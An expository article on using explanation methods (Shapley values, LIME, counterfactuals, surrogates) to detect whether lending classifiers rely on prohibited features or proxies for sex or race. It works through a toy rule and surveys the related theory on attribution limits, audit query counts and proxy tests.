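# Using explanations to detect reliance on prohibited features in classifiers

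## What it means for a classifier to rely on a prohibited feature

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories using recorded facts about them. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to pick applicants for interview. Most classifiers now come from machine learning, in which a program fits the rule to records of past cases and no person writes it out. Many countries forbid basing such decisions on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which a decision may not lawfully or ethically depend. A learned rule can depend on one even if nobody intended it to, and reading the rule seldom helps because it may consist of many thousands of fitted numbers. Researchers have therefore built tools that produce explanations, short accounts of what drove a model's output. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues,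 2019) lists fairness checks among the uses of these tools.

A credit-scoring classifier estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, using inputs, or features, such as income and past repayments. The lender approves everyone whose estimated chance is above a threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that the best achievable rule generally has this form, with a threshold that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a default costs six times what a good loan earns (the chapter's illustrative figure), lending breaks even at a repayment chance of six in seven, so the threshold is about 86%. Training gives weight to whatever features help predict repayment, whether or not the lender is allowed to use them.

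### One rule and four questions

Suppose that 500 women and 500 men apply for a loan. The lender records whether each applicant has sufficient income and whether they have a "college flag", which marks people who attended one of a few colleges with mostly female students. It does not record sex. In total, 200 women and 10 men have the flag. In each sex, 70% of applicants have sufficient income, whether or not they have the flag. Rule P approves applicants with sufficient income and no flag, so it approves 210 women (42%) and 343 men (68.6%).

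Whether Rule P discriminates by sex depends on which of these one means to ask:

- Is the protected attribute an input?
- Would changing it change the decision?
- Can the other inputs reveal it?
- Do outcomes differ between groups?

Sex is not an input to Rule P, and a list of the inputs is enough to show that.

A model relies on a feature when changing that feature's value, with all other inputs held fixed, would change the model's output for some people. Changing an applicant's sex in this way would not change Rule P's decision. Rule P does rely on the flag, because changing it would change the decision for each of the 700 applicants with sufficient income. The rule refuses the 147 of them who carry the flag but would approve them without it, and it would refuse the other 553 if they carried it.

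*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes the effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed from the effect of a change in the real world, where other inputs may change too. In one of its examples, a rule adds two inputs in a population where the second always cancels the first. The rule relies on the first input, but a real-world change in that input would not affect anyone's score because the second input would offset it.

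The experiment is easy to run on models that accept free text. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) varied the sex, race, age and other attributes of credit applicants and collected ratings from 18 language models. Being a woman raised the rating in 16 of them. Fourteen favored Black applicants, but others, including Claude Sonnet 5, rated them lower than White applicants.

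Other inputs can reveal an applicant's sex. Of the 210 applicants with the flag, 200 are women, so guessing "woman" for an applicant with the flag is right 95% of the time. That makes the flag a proxy, meaning an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Guessing "woman" for everyone with the flag and "man" for everyone else is right for only 69% of all applicants, because 300 women do not have the flag. A proxy can also be present in the data without affecting a model's decisions. Tschantz compares the sentence "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" with the claim that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race. The first can be true even when the lender's model ignores zip codes.

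Outcomes do differ between the groups, by 26.6 percentage points.

Tschantz surveyed earlier definitions of proxy discrimination and found that they combine roughly the same elements in different ways, with no combination clearly both necessary and sufficient. Correlation alone is not enough to identify a proxy, because nearly any interesting variable correlates a little with race, and an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag almost every input. A genetic test for the sickle-cell gene correlates with race, but a model that uses the test to predict sickle-cell anemia is hardly using it as a stand-in for race. Similarly, Sharma (2026), a researcher at the lender Upstart, notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that credit scores clearly differ between demographic groups but the lending industry still accepts them as inputs.

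A prohibited feature is an input that a model must not use in a given decision, either a protected attribute or a forbidden proxy for one. Calling a feature prohibited takes a judgment that statistics cannot supply, and which proxies are forbidden is a legal or ethical question. In the example, we assume that the college flag is forbidden and income is allowed.

### Why deleting the attribute does not settle the matter

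The simplest safeguard is to leave the protected attribute out of the data. US lenders do this to comply with fair-lending law, and researchers call it blindness or fairness through unawareness. If the attribute is sex, for example, this guarantees that sex is not an input and that changing it alone would not change the classifier's output. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call unawareness ineffective because of redundant encodings, which are ways of predicting the protected attribute from other features. The attribute may be predictable from a single feature, such as the name on a résumé, or from a combination, such as a person's browsing history (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). Sharma adds ZIP codes and occupations as examples.

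Combinations of features are the harder case because weak signals add up. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve among women and among men, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best possible guess at a person's sex from that feature alone is right about 54% of the time. With 100 independent features of the same kind, it is right 84% of the time, and with 400, about 98%. None of these features would look suspicious to a reviewer on its own. *Classification* concludes that if a classifier used the sensitive attribute and someone deletes it, retraining on a large set of features will find the redundant encoding and arrive at essentially the same function.

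Rule P could arise if past loan officers turned away many women and the lender trained its model to imitate their decisions. With sex deleted from the file, the flag is the closest substitute left, and a learning program would give it weight simply because that improves the fit.

Real credit data may reveal less about gender than the general argument suggests. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) used 30,000 records of Taiwanese credit customers to train models to predict each customer's gender from the other inputs. Their best score was 0.65, meaning that, given one woman and one man picked at random, the model would correctly identify which was which 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They present this as proof that ordinary fairness audits are insufficient, which seems too strong. The scores were higher when the inputs included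 age and marital status, both of which US credit law also protects. The experiment also measures how well gender can be predicted from the data, and a model that predicts default need not use that information.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports that removing gender and race from the training data did not make the models' decisions more equitable. Some discrimination persisted even when the experimenters also removed the features most correlated with the protected attributes, which they attributed to proxies non-linearly related to those attributes.

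There is also a serious case for leaving the protected attribute out of a model. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, compared models trained with and without it on US census data about income and employment and on Swiss records of job seekers. Leaving it out narrowed the gap in favorable predictions between groups by 15% to 80% and reduced accuracy by less than 1%. They explain this using logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Group membership shifts the total by the same amount for everyone, but this changes the probability most in the middle, where the curve is steepest. A shift that raises a probability from 90% to 95% would raise another from 50% to 68%, and 50% is the usual threshold, so shifts there change decisions.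 In a small model of New York incomes with two inputs, education and sex, a woman needed roughly a master's degree for a favorable prediction and a man needed an associate's degree. Without sex as an input, both needed the same level of education, and accuracy went from 70.0% to 69.9%.

None of that data concerns lending, and Höltgen and Oliver do not offer unawareness as a full solution. Still, their results suggest that deleting a prohibited feature has some use. Deletion removes one way the feature can influence the classifier, though the others remain.

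Deleting a prohibited feature can also introduce errors. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform whose model excludes race and gender. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women were paying more than their risk warranted. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built a blind model from the same inputs. That model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. Adding race and gender as inputs corrected both errors, though using such a model would break US law. The likely mechanism is that a blind model has to give the same score to men and women with identical files, even if the women repay more reliably. Such a model does not rely on a prohibited feature, so an audit that looks only for reliance would pass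 it. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) recommends letting lenders include protected data that they have collected responsibly.

### Equal outcomes from different rules

An auditor who learns little from the list of inputs can turn to the decisions. The adverse impact ratio is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. For Rule P it is 42 / 68.6, or 0.61, well under the 0.8 that serves as a rough warning line in US practice. Demographic parity is the requirement that approval rates be equal:

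Pr(approved | woman) = Pr(approved | man)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, applies the same requirement only to people who would in fact repay:

Pr(approved | woman, would repay) = Pr(approved | man, would repay)

One objection to demographic parity is that a lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect predictor of repayment if the groups repay at different rates.

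In a second population, also of 500 women and 500 men, 43% of the women and 70% of the men have sufficient income. Rule N approves people based on income alone.

| | Rule P, first population | Rule N, second population |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | sufficient income and no flag | sufficient income |
| Women approved | 210 (42%) | 215 (43%) |
| Men approved | 343 (68.6%) | 350 (70%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.61 | 0.61 |
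| Refused despite sufficient income | 140 women, 7 men | nobody |

The two lenders have nearly the same approval rates, but one rejects 140 women because of where they studied, while the other's rates reflect a difference in income that existed before anyone applied. That difference may well be unjust, but it would need a different remedy. Coots and colleagues criticize adverse impact ratios in real lending for the same reason, since a low approval rate can reflect discrimination or a difference in creditworthiness.

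Equal opportunity sometimes does better at telling the two rules apart. Suppose that in both populations exactly the people with sufficient income would repay. Rule P then approves 60% of the women who would repay and 98% of the men, while Rule N approves all of them. Suppose instead that in the first population the applicants with the flag would all have defaulted. Then Rule P also approves everyone who would repay, so both rules satisfy equal opportunity. A table of sex, approval and repayment looks almost the same for the two lenders, even though Rule P still relies on the flag. In practice the lender would not have the full table, because people it turned down never get the chance to repay.

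Hardt and colleagues proved that no test based only on score, race and repayment can always tell whether a score relies on a stand-in for race, however much data the auditor has. They constructed two scenarios in which these three quantities have the same joint distribution. In one, the most accurate score adds together a stand-in for race, such as the language spoken at home, and a measure of financial activity. In the other, the most accurate score is wealth alone, which happens to differ by race.

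This is a reason to examine how a model reaches its decisions, but Hardt and colleagues warn that even the values of the features are little help to someone who does not know what the features mean. In the running example, income is itself a clue to sex in the second population. Guessing "man" for sufficient income and "woman" otherwise is right 63.5% of the time there, not far short of the 69% for guessing from the flag in the first population. An explanation may be able to show that Rule P depends on the flag and Rule N on income, but the knowledge that the flag is prohibited and income is allowed has to come from another source.

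### Kinds of explanation

Some models, such as Rule P, need no separate explanation because they fit in a sentence, and anyone who reads Rule P can see that it includes the flag. For models too complex to read, auditors depend on what Murdoch and colleagues call post hoc methods, which extract information about the relationships a trained model has learned. The standard for judging such a method is its descriptive accuracy, the degree to which it objectively captures those relationships. A method could accurately describe how a model uses most of its inputs and still miss the one that an audit is about.

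Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in a prediction. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of one applicant's file, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. SHAP, the common software for Shapley values, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be revealed. For example, Rule P refuses a woman who has sufficient income and a flag. Before anything about her is known, her chance of approval is the overall rate, 0.553. If the flag is revealed first, her chance drops to zero and income changes nothing. If income is revealed first, her chance rises to 0.79, and then the flag reduces it to zero. Averaging the two orders gives the flag −0.67 and income +0.12.

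A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate a complex one, so that an auditor can read it instead of the original. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) showed in *Distill-and-Compare* that this can work with only a table of past cases and their scores. In one check, they used a known police scoring rule with three terms, weighted 3, 1 and 1. The surrogate recovered those weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

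A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision. Under Rule P, 147 refused applicants would be told that they would have been approved without the flag. Another 237 have no flag but too little income, and they would get exactly the same explanation as under Rule N. An auditor who sampled only from that group would find no sign that Rule P relies on the flag.

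Concept-based explanations suit models whose individual raw inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, mean little on their own. The auditor supplies examples of a concept people would recognize, such as gender, and looks for a corresponding pattern in the model's internal values. The auditor then measures how much the output changes when that pattern gets stronger or weaker.

Language models can also give written reasons alongside a decision. These are the easiest explanations to obtain and read, but the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, so there is no guarantee that they describe what influenced the decision. An influence that the stated reasoning omits is called an unverbalized bias. For example, a model might reject applicants because of the college flag but write only about their incomes.

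## What theory says explanations can and cannot prove

It is hard to prove anything about written reasons. Shapley values are easier to study because they have an exact definition, and much of the mathematical work on explanations concerns them. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its players. For a classifier, the players are its n features, and v(S) is the model's average output when one knows only the features in a set S. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, write the Shapley value of feature i as

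φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the average output when one learns feature i after already knowing S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The formula leaves open how to compute v(S). A classifier needs a value for every input, so the software has to fill in the features that one is pretending not to know. Independent Shapley values fill them in from people picked at random, whatever the known features are. Conditional Shapley values fill them in only from people who share the known features. (The literature also uses "interventional" and "off-manifold" for the independent kind, and "observational" and "on-manifold" for the conditional kind.)

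### One refusal, calculated both ways

Take again the woman with sufficient income and the college flag, whom Rule P refuses. Suppose that the auditor adds her sex to the list of features, although Rule P never receives it. Her chance of approval then depends on what one knows about her:

| Known about her | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| Woman | 0.553 | 0.42 |
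| Sufficient income | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Woman with sufficient income | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Flag, with or without anything else | 0 | 0 |

Learning that she is a woman doesn't change the independent average, because the software still gives her the flag 21% of the time, the rate among all applicants. The conditional average uses the 40% rate among women, so her chance drops from 0.553 to 0.42.

Three features can come in six orders. Sex comes first in two of them and between income and the flag in one. In the other three it comes after the flag, when her chance is already zero. Her conditional value for sex is therefore

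2/6 × (0.42 − 0.553) + 1/6 × (0.60 − 0.79) = −0.076

The same procedure gives the other values:

| Feature | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | −0.67 | −0.59 |
| Sufficient income | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Sex | 0 | −0.08 |

Before rounding, each column adds up to −0.553, the gap between her own chance of zero and the average.

The independent values describe how the output changes when one input changes and the rest stay fixed, which is close to the definition of reliance. The conditional values describe how much learning a fact about the applicant should shift one's expectation of the decision. Her sex gets a conditional value of −0.08 because women are more likely to have the flag, even though Rule P would give a man with the same file the same decision.

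### Which calculation suits an audit

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent values. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world, so we can find out what an input does by setting it by hand and leaving the others as they were. Their counterexample to conditional values has two yes/no features that always agree, each "yes" half the time, and a model that outputs feature 1. When both are "yes", conditional values credit each feature with 0.25. Independent values give 0.5 to feature 1 and nothing to feature 2, which the model ignores. A nonzero conditional value therefore does not show that a model uses a feature. SHAP was originally defined with conditional values, with independent ones as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think the independent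 values are the right ones to use.

Frye and colleagues argue for conditional values instead. Filling in features independently creates people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history. Training does not constrain a model's outputs for such people, so the outputs may be erratic, and they go into the explanation. Frye and colleagues also show that two models can make identical predictions for everyone in the data even though only one has gender as an input. Independent values can assign credit to gender in just one of the models, while conditional values are the same for both. They consider the conditional result correct because any gender bias in the predictions is also the same.

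Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between independent and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value. When they set the top features to the average one after another, the predicted risk fell much faster with the independent ranking. This is not very surprising, because conditional values give credit to inputs the model doesn't use, and changing those inputs cannot lower its prediction. In a biological example, where the aim was to find which genes drive a response to a drug, the conditional ranking did better.

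In the same paper, Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on a health survey of 25,535 people, without body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with inputs that the model did have. Chen and colleagues suggest that fairness audits could use the same calculation to reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that the developer had excluded, though they add that checking correlations would also find inputs that stand in for the excluded feature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of whether to use conditional values a source of controversy.

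The running example suggests a limit to the conditional approach. For a woman refused by Rule N, the income-only rule, the chance of approval is 0.565 if one knows nothing about her, 0.43 if one knows her sex, and zero once one knows her income. Her conditional value for sex is half of 0.43 − 0.565, or about −0.07. That is almost the same as the −0.08 under Rule P, although only Rule P uses the forbidden flag. The conditional value reflects the difference in approvals by sex, which a table of approval rates already shows. The independent values do separate the rules, because the flag ranks first under Rule P and income ranks first under Rule N.

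Independent values therefore seem the better default for an audit of reliance. The objection about impossible people is serious when a model has dozens of closely related inputs, but it doesn't apply to the first population of the example, where every combination of sex, flag and income occurs.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a compromise that splits a feature's total effect on the prediction into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. If sex influences which college people attend and has no other effect, the woman's −0.08 would be entirely indirect. This split is more informative than the number alone. But the auditor has to supply the assumptions about what causes what, and people who disagree about whether a lender's income requirement is fair may well disagree about those assumptions too.

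### When two inputs always agree

Suppose that the lender also records whether an applicant ever had an account at one of its campus branches, and that exactly the 210 applicants with the flag did. Assume that the lender may use this record. Two descriptions of the lender's decisions are now available:

- approve applicants with sufficient income and no flag
- approve applicants with sufficient income and no campus account

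A surrogate model fitted to the classifier's decisions on the 1,000 applicants could take either of two forms. Both reproduce every decision, but only one uses the prohibited feature. Collecting data on more applicants of the same kind would not help distinguish the two forms.

For the same refused woman, with sex left off the list, conditional Shapley values give the flag and the account −0.32 each, whichever of them the rule uses. Independent values give −0.67 to the input the rule uses and zero to the other, because the software tests the model on invented applicants who have the flag but no account. Frye and colleagues object to using such invented applicants, but here they make it possible to tell which input the rule uses.

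Even if the same women lose out either way, which of the two inputs the rule uses matters once a real applicant has one and not the other. It may also matter to a court.

Chance can largely determine which of the two inputs a trained model relies on, since both fit the past equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), whose theorems have computer-checked proofs, finds that when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information, rankings of their importance from a single model can flip up to 50% of the time. An auditor who explains this month's model and finds that the campus account ranks highest has therefore learned little about what the model will use after the lender retrains it.

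### What a zero attribution proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for one large group of methods, it can be badly wrong to conclude that a model ignores a feature because the feature's attribution is zero. This is the conclusion auditors would most like to draw from an attribution.

The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions for a person add up to the model's output for that person minus its average output over a baseline population, as in the calculations above. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its contribution were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

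The theorems also need two conditions. First, the feature must vary over a continuous range around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline population must lie outside the interval the auditor is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior near the applicant with piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

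Under those conditions, for any attribution and any local behavior, some model in the class has both. A feature may have an attribution of zero and still have a steep effect on the applicant's score, or have a large attribution and no effect. This is because the attribution depends on the model's outputs across the whole baseline population, while the auditor wants to know only how the model behaves near one person.

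Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about audits. Call the chance of catching a model that depends on the feature the test's sensitivity, and the chance of clearing a model that does not its specificity, each taken for the worst model of its kind. For any test that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the test has at least an 80% chance of flagging every model that depends on the feature, it also has at least an 80% chance of flagging at least one model that does not. An auditor who ignored the model and flagged it at random 80% of the time would do as well.

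This is a worst-case result, but there is some evidence that ordinary models can behave like the worst case. For a family of one-input curves too simple for the main theorem, with one coefficient drawn at random, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. In nearly all their tests, SHAP predicted the effect of small changes to a feature about as well as guessing. Plain gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes at the applicant's values, and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data.

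An input that the model uses can also get a zero simply because the applicant's value is average. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the independent Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it. Anyone who checked a second applicant with a different income would see that the model uses income.

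The opposite inference fails even for Rule P. Suppose a woman has the flag and too little income. Learning either fact lowers her chance of approval to zero, so the flag and income each get −0.28. Removing the flag would still not get her the loan. The flag's attribution correctly reflects that the rule penalizes the flag in general, but we can learn little from it about her own case.

When applicants have no flag and too little income, their counterfactual explanations mention only income, but their Shapley values still include +0.07 for not having the flag. An auditor who saw only these applicants' explanations would therefore have a sign that the rule uses the flag.

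The theorems don't cover the flag itself, because a yes/no input has no nearby values. (Bilodeau and colleagues say the proofs would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values.) If the flag and income are the only inputs, and the proportions are those of the first population, one can check by hand that every yes/no rule that uses the flag gives it a nonzero independent value for every applicant.

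Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, studied the common practice of averaging the size of a feature's independent Shapley values over many data points and dropping the feature if the average is small. They found that this is unsafe as usually done. In their example, the data lie on a ring, and one feature's Shapley value is zero at every point of the ring even though the model plainly depends on that feature.

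They also proved that Shapley values can show that a model does not depend on a feature, which is perhaps the most useful result for auditors. The test has to cover every combination that can be formed by mixing features from different people, not just one applicant or the real applicants in the data. A feature's Shapley value is zero for all of these combinations if and only if the model's output does not depend on the feature anywhere among them. If the values are small instead of zero, a similar result limits how much removing the feature could matter. In practice, the auditor only has to shuffle each column of the data separately before running the software.

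### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. They do not conclude that the auditor's question is unanswerable.

This is very easy for the flag. The auditor submits the same file twice, once with the flag and once without, and compares the decisions. Under Rule P, the decisions differ for 70% of applicants, so the chance of seeing no difference among four randomly chosen applicants is below 1%.

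Inputs that vary continuously are slightly harder to test, because the model might react only to certain values. The theory therefore needs a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the auditor wants to know whether moving one input by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By the paper's formula, each random trial has at least a 40% chance of detecting such a dependence, and five trials have at least a 92% chance. The test never flags a model that does not react at all. The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs the auditor varies together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs give a detection rate above 90%.

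Direct tests require the auditor to choose which input to test. Under Rule P there is no sex field to switch, and an auditor who does not think of the flag will miss it. A list of attributions showing −0.67 for the flag would point the auditor to it, and two runs of the model can then confirm that the model uses it. We think it makes sense to use explanations to find suspect inputs quickly, and then to check those inputs with direct tests, which are much better proof.

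### How many queries an audit takes

Lenders seldom hand over their models, so an outside auditor may have to test them by submitting made-up applications. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) asked whether getting an explanation with each decision reduces the number of applications needed. They audit feature sensitivity, defined as the share of input pairs, identical except for one feature, that get different decisions. The auditor knows the general type of model the owner uses and, at first, trusts the owner's answers.

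Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs. If at least a fraction ε of pairs get different decisions, about (1/ε) × log(1/δ) pairs are enough to find such a pair with probability 1 − δ. For example, if one pair in a thousand gets different decisions, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3,000 pairs.

An auditor can tell whether a linear model uses a prohibited feature from a single query that returns a counterfactual explanation. Suppose that a lender gives 3 points per unit of income, 4 points per unit of savings and nothing for age, and that an applicant is 5 points short. The nearest point at which she would pass has 0.6 more units of income, 0.8 more units of savings and the same age. In general, the nearest point with a different decision changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the auditor only has to check whether age changed.

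The result depends on allowing an explanation to be any point, including one that no applicant could match. Rule P, for example, is a linear model that approves applicants when income minus flag exceeds 0.5, with each feature coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For an applicant with no flag and too little income, the nearest point on the boundary has an income of 0.25 and a flag of −0.25, which shows that the rule uses the flag. But no applicant can have a negative flag, and no lender would cite one in a refusal letter. An explanation restricted to possible applicants would mention only income.

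Anchors, which are explanations that give a range of inputs within which the decision stays (almost) the same, help less. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income, and the auditor asks about a person earning $50,000, who passes. "Everyone earning more than $50,000 passes" is a true anchor, but the auditor could already have worked that out. With anchors this unhelpful, the number of queries the auditor needs for a linear model grows with the number of features times log(1/ε), about the same as for learning the whole model without explanations.

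Typical anchors are better than that. On US census data about income, they let the auditor recover the model's weights with less than half as many queries. Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes/no questions, and used the path of questions behind each decision as the explanation. In the worst case the auditor may need about as many queries as the tree has nodes. For a 1,030-node tree trained on credit-default data, the auditor needed 54 queries on average to find that the tree used sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

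All of this assumes that the auditor knows the model's type. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, show how much this assumption matters. They start with all the models the auditor considers possible and keep those that match the decision for one person. They call an explanation informative if keeping only the models that also match the explanation narrows down the possible decisions for other people.

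SHAP and anchors fail this test if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but pass if the tree's depth is limited. Counterfactual explanations fail if the model could be any smooth function, but pass if there is a limit on how fast its output can change. In the cases where these methods fail, no finite number of explanations is enough to pass.

This makes the single-query result in *XAudit* look less general, though it is still relevant to lending, where a logistic regression with a cutoff counts as linear. Günther and colleagues recommend supplying explanations together with further information, such as how stable the model's outputs are. An auditor could reasonably ask a lender for a guarantee of that kind, and might learn more from it than from many more explanations.

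### Checking explanations without trusting the lender

A model's owner can make standard explanations show no reliance on a prohibited feature even when the model relies on it. An outsider may therefore want to verify the explanations before using them.

Verifying explanations can take more samples than testing a classifier directly. Yadav and colleagues consider a model owner who reports decisions correctly but may misreport anchors. By their bound, checking an anchor's stated accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 samples. Directly testing pairs of inputs for a dependence that affects 1% of them takes about 300 pairs and no explanations. They advise auditors who suspect dishonesty to use the direct test.

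Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study a weaker auditor, who cannot choose the queries. For example, a campaign group that collects decision letters from loan applicants would have only a random sample of people, the decisions they got and the explanations that came with them.

An explanation can be treated as a simple rule that is supposed to describe the model's decisions within some region around the applicant. For example, a lender might write to an applicant that, among people of about her age, income and length of employment, it refuses anyone with more than two late payments. Checking this rule requires letters to other people in the same region. If the region contains one applicant in 10,000, then 10,000 letters will include about one such person, which is too few to tell whether the rule holds.

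Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the group cannot get around this problem by combining weak evidence from many regions. The number of data points needed to estimate how often explanations are seriously wrong grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With fewer points, any auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of a bad estimate for some model and set of explanations. They also give a method that succeeds with about the required number, so the size of the regions determines how much data the audit needs.

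The region an explanation covers can be tiny when a model has many inputs. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. With d inputs, a straight-line explanation at a point on the outer sphere either misdescribes at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. That limit is about one point in 20,000 with 10 inputs and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

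Real lending data may not look like nested spheres, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can sometimes be checked on tables with few columns. Their results do not cover Shapley values, which do not come with a region. An explanation that passes their check is also not necessarily trustworthy, since a rule can fit the decisions in its region and still mislead. Still, the result weakens the hope that refused applicants could keep a lender honest by comparing letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the way forward is an independent auditor with more access to the model. Audits of deployed systems have had to deal with the question of access in practice.

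*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), goes further and concludes that post hoc explanations are "structurally incapable" of certifying procedural fairness, meaning that a model judges people in different groups by the same criteria. This seems right for large models that an auditor can query on only a small fraction of possible inputs, but it is too strong as a general rule. Rule P has two yes/no inputs, so an auditor could submit all four possible files and learn exactly how it decides. The auditor would still have to establish that the answers came from the model the lender uses on real applicants.

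## Tests of whether an input reveals a protected group

An auditor who knows exactly how Rule P decides may still not know that the college flag is related to sex. Finding that out requires data about the applicants. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) use the term "proxy capacity" for the extent to which one can recreate a protected attribute from another variable. They distinguish it from proxy use, which concerns whether a model's decisions depend on what the input reveals.

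The flag is a simple proxy because it is a single feature. A complex proxy is a set of features that together reveal the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that started admitting girls in a particular year. Once the school has many female graduates, attendance alone reveals little about sex, and age alone reveals nothing, but everyone above a certain age who attended is male.

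Correlation, the obvious measure of capacity, can understate how much an input reveals about some applicants. Of the applicants with the flag, 95% are women, but the flag's correlation with sex is only 0.47, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlation averages over all 1,000 applicants, and the 790 without the flag are a mixture of 300 women and 490 men. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, has the same weakness. Knowing whether applicants have the flag removes only about 19% of the uncertainty about their sex.

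Weerts and colleagues examined the Adult dataset, which holds 1994 US census records on 48,842 people. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, all but one are male, and all but three of the 2,331 wives are female. This pattern became obvious only in a table of counts. The column's mutual information with sex was only 0.271, on a scale they describe as running from 0 to 1. That figure matches a calculation in natural logarithms, for which the maximum here is about 0.64, so it is a larger share of the maximum than their scale implies.

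### Looking for the most revealing value

Sharma proposes a test that uses a maximum instead of an average. The auditor divides a feature's values into regions, finds the share of people in each region who belong to the protected group, and takes the largest share. Each value of a yes/no feature can be its own region. For a number such as income, the auditor might sort the applicants and cut the list into ten equal parts. The choice of regions affects the result, since a single region containing everyone would give the group's overall share, while one region per person would always give 100%.

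The feature counts as a proxy if the largest share reaches a threshold T. Sharma derives T from a Bayes factor B, which is how many times more common a value is inside the group than outside it. If the group makes up a fraction π of all applicants, then

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The flag has a Bayes factor of 20, because 40% of women and 2% of men have it. Half the applicants are women, so setting B at 20 gives a threshold of 10 / 10.5, or 0.952. The share of women among people with the flag is 200 / 210, which is also 0.952, so the flag only just counts as a proxy.

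For a group that makes up 3% of applicants, the same Bayes factor gives a threshold of 0.382. Suppose 40% of this group and 2% of everyone else share some value. Among 1,000 applicants, 12 members of the group and about 19 other people would have it, so about 38% of those with the value would be in the group. The value is as strong a sign of membership as the flag, even though most people who have it are outside the group. A fixed cutoff of 95% would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for a group this small, but only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80% of applicants.

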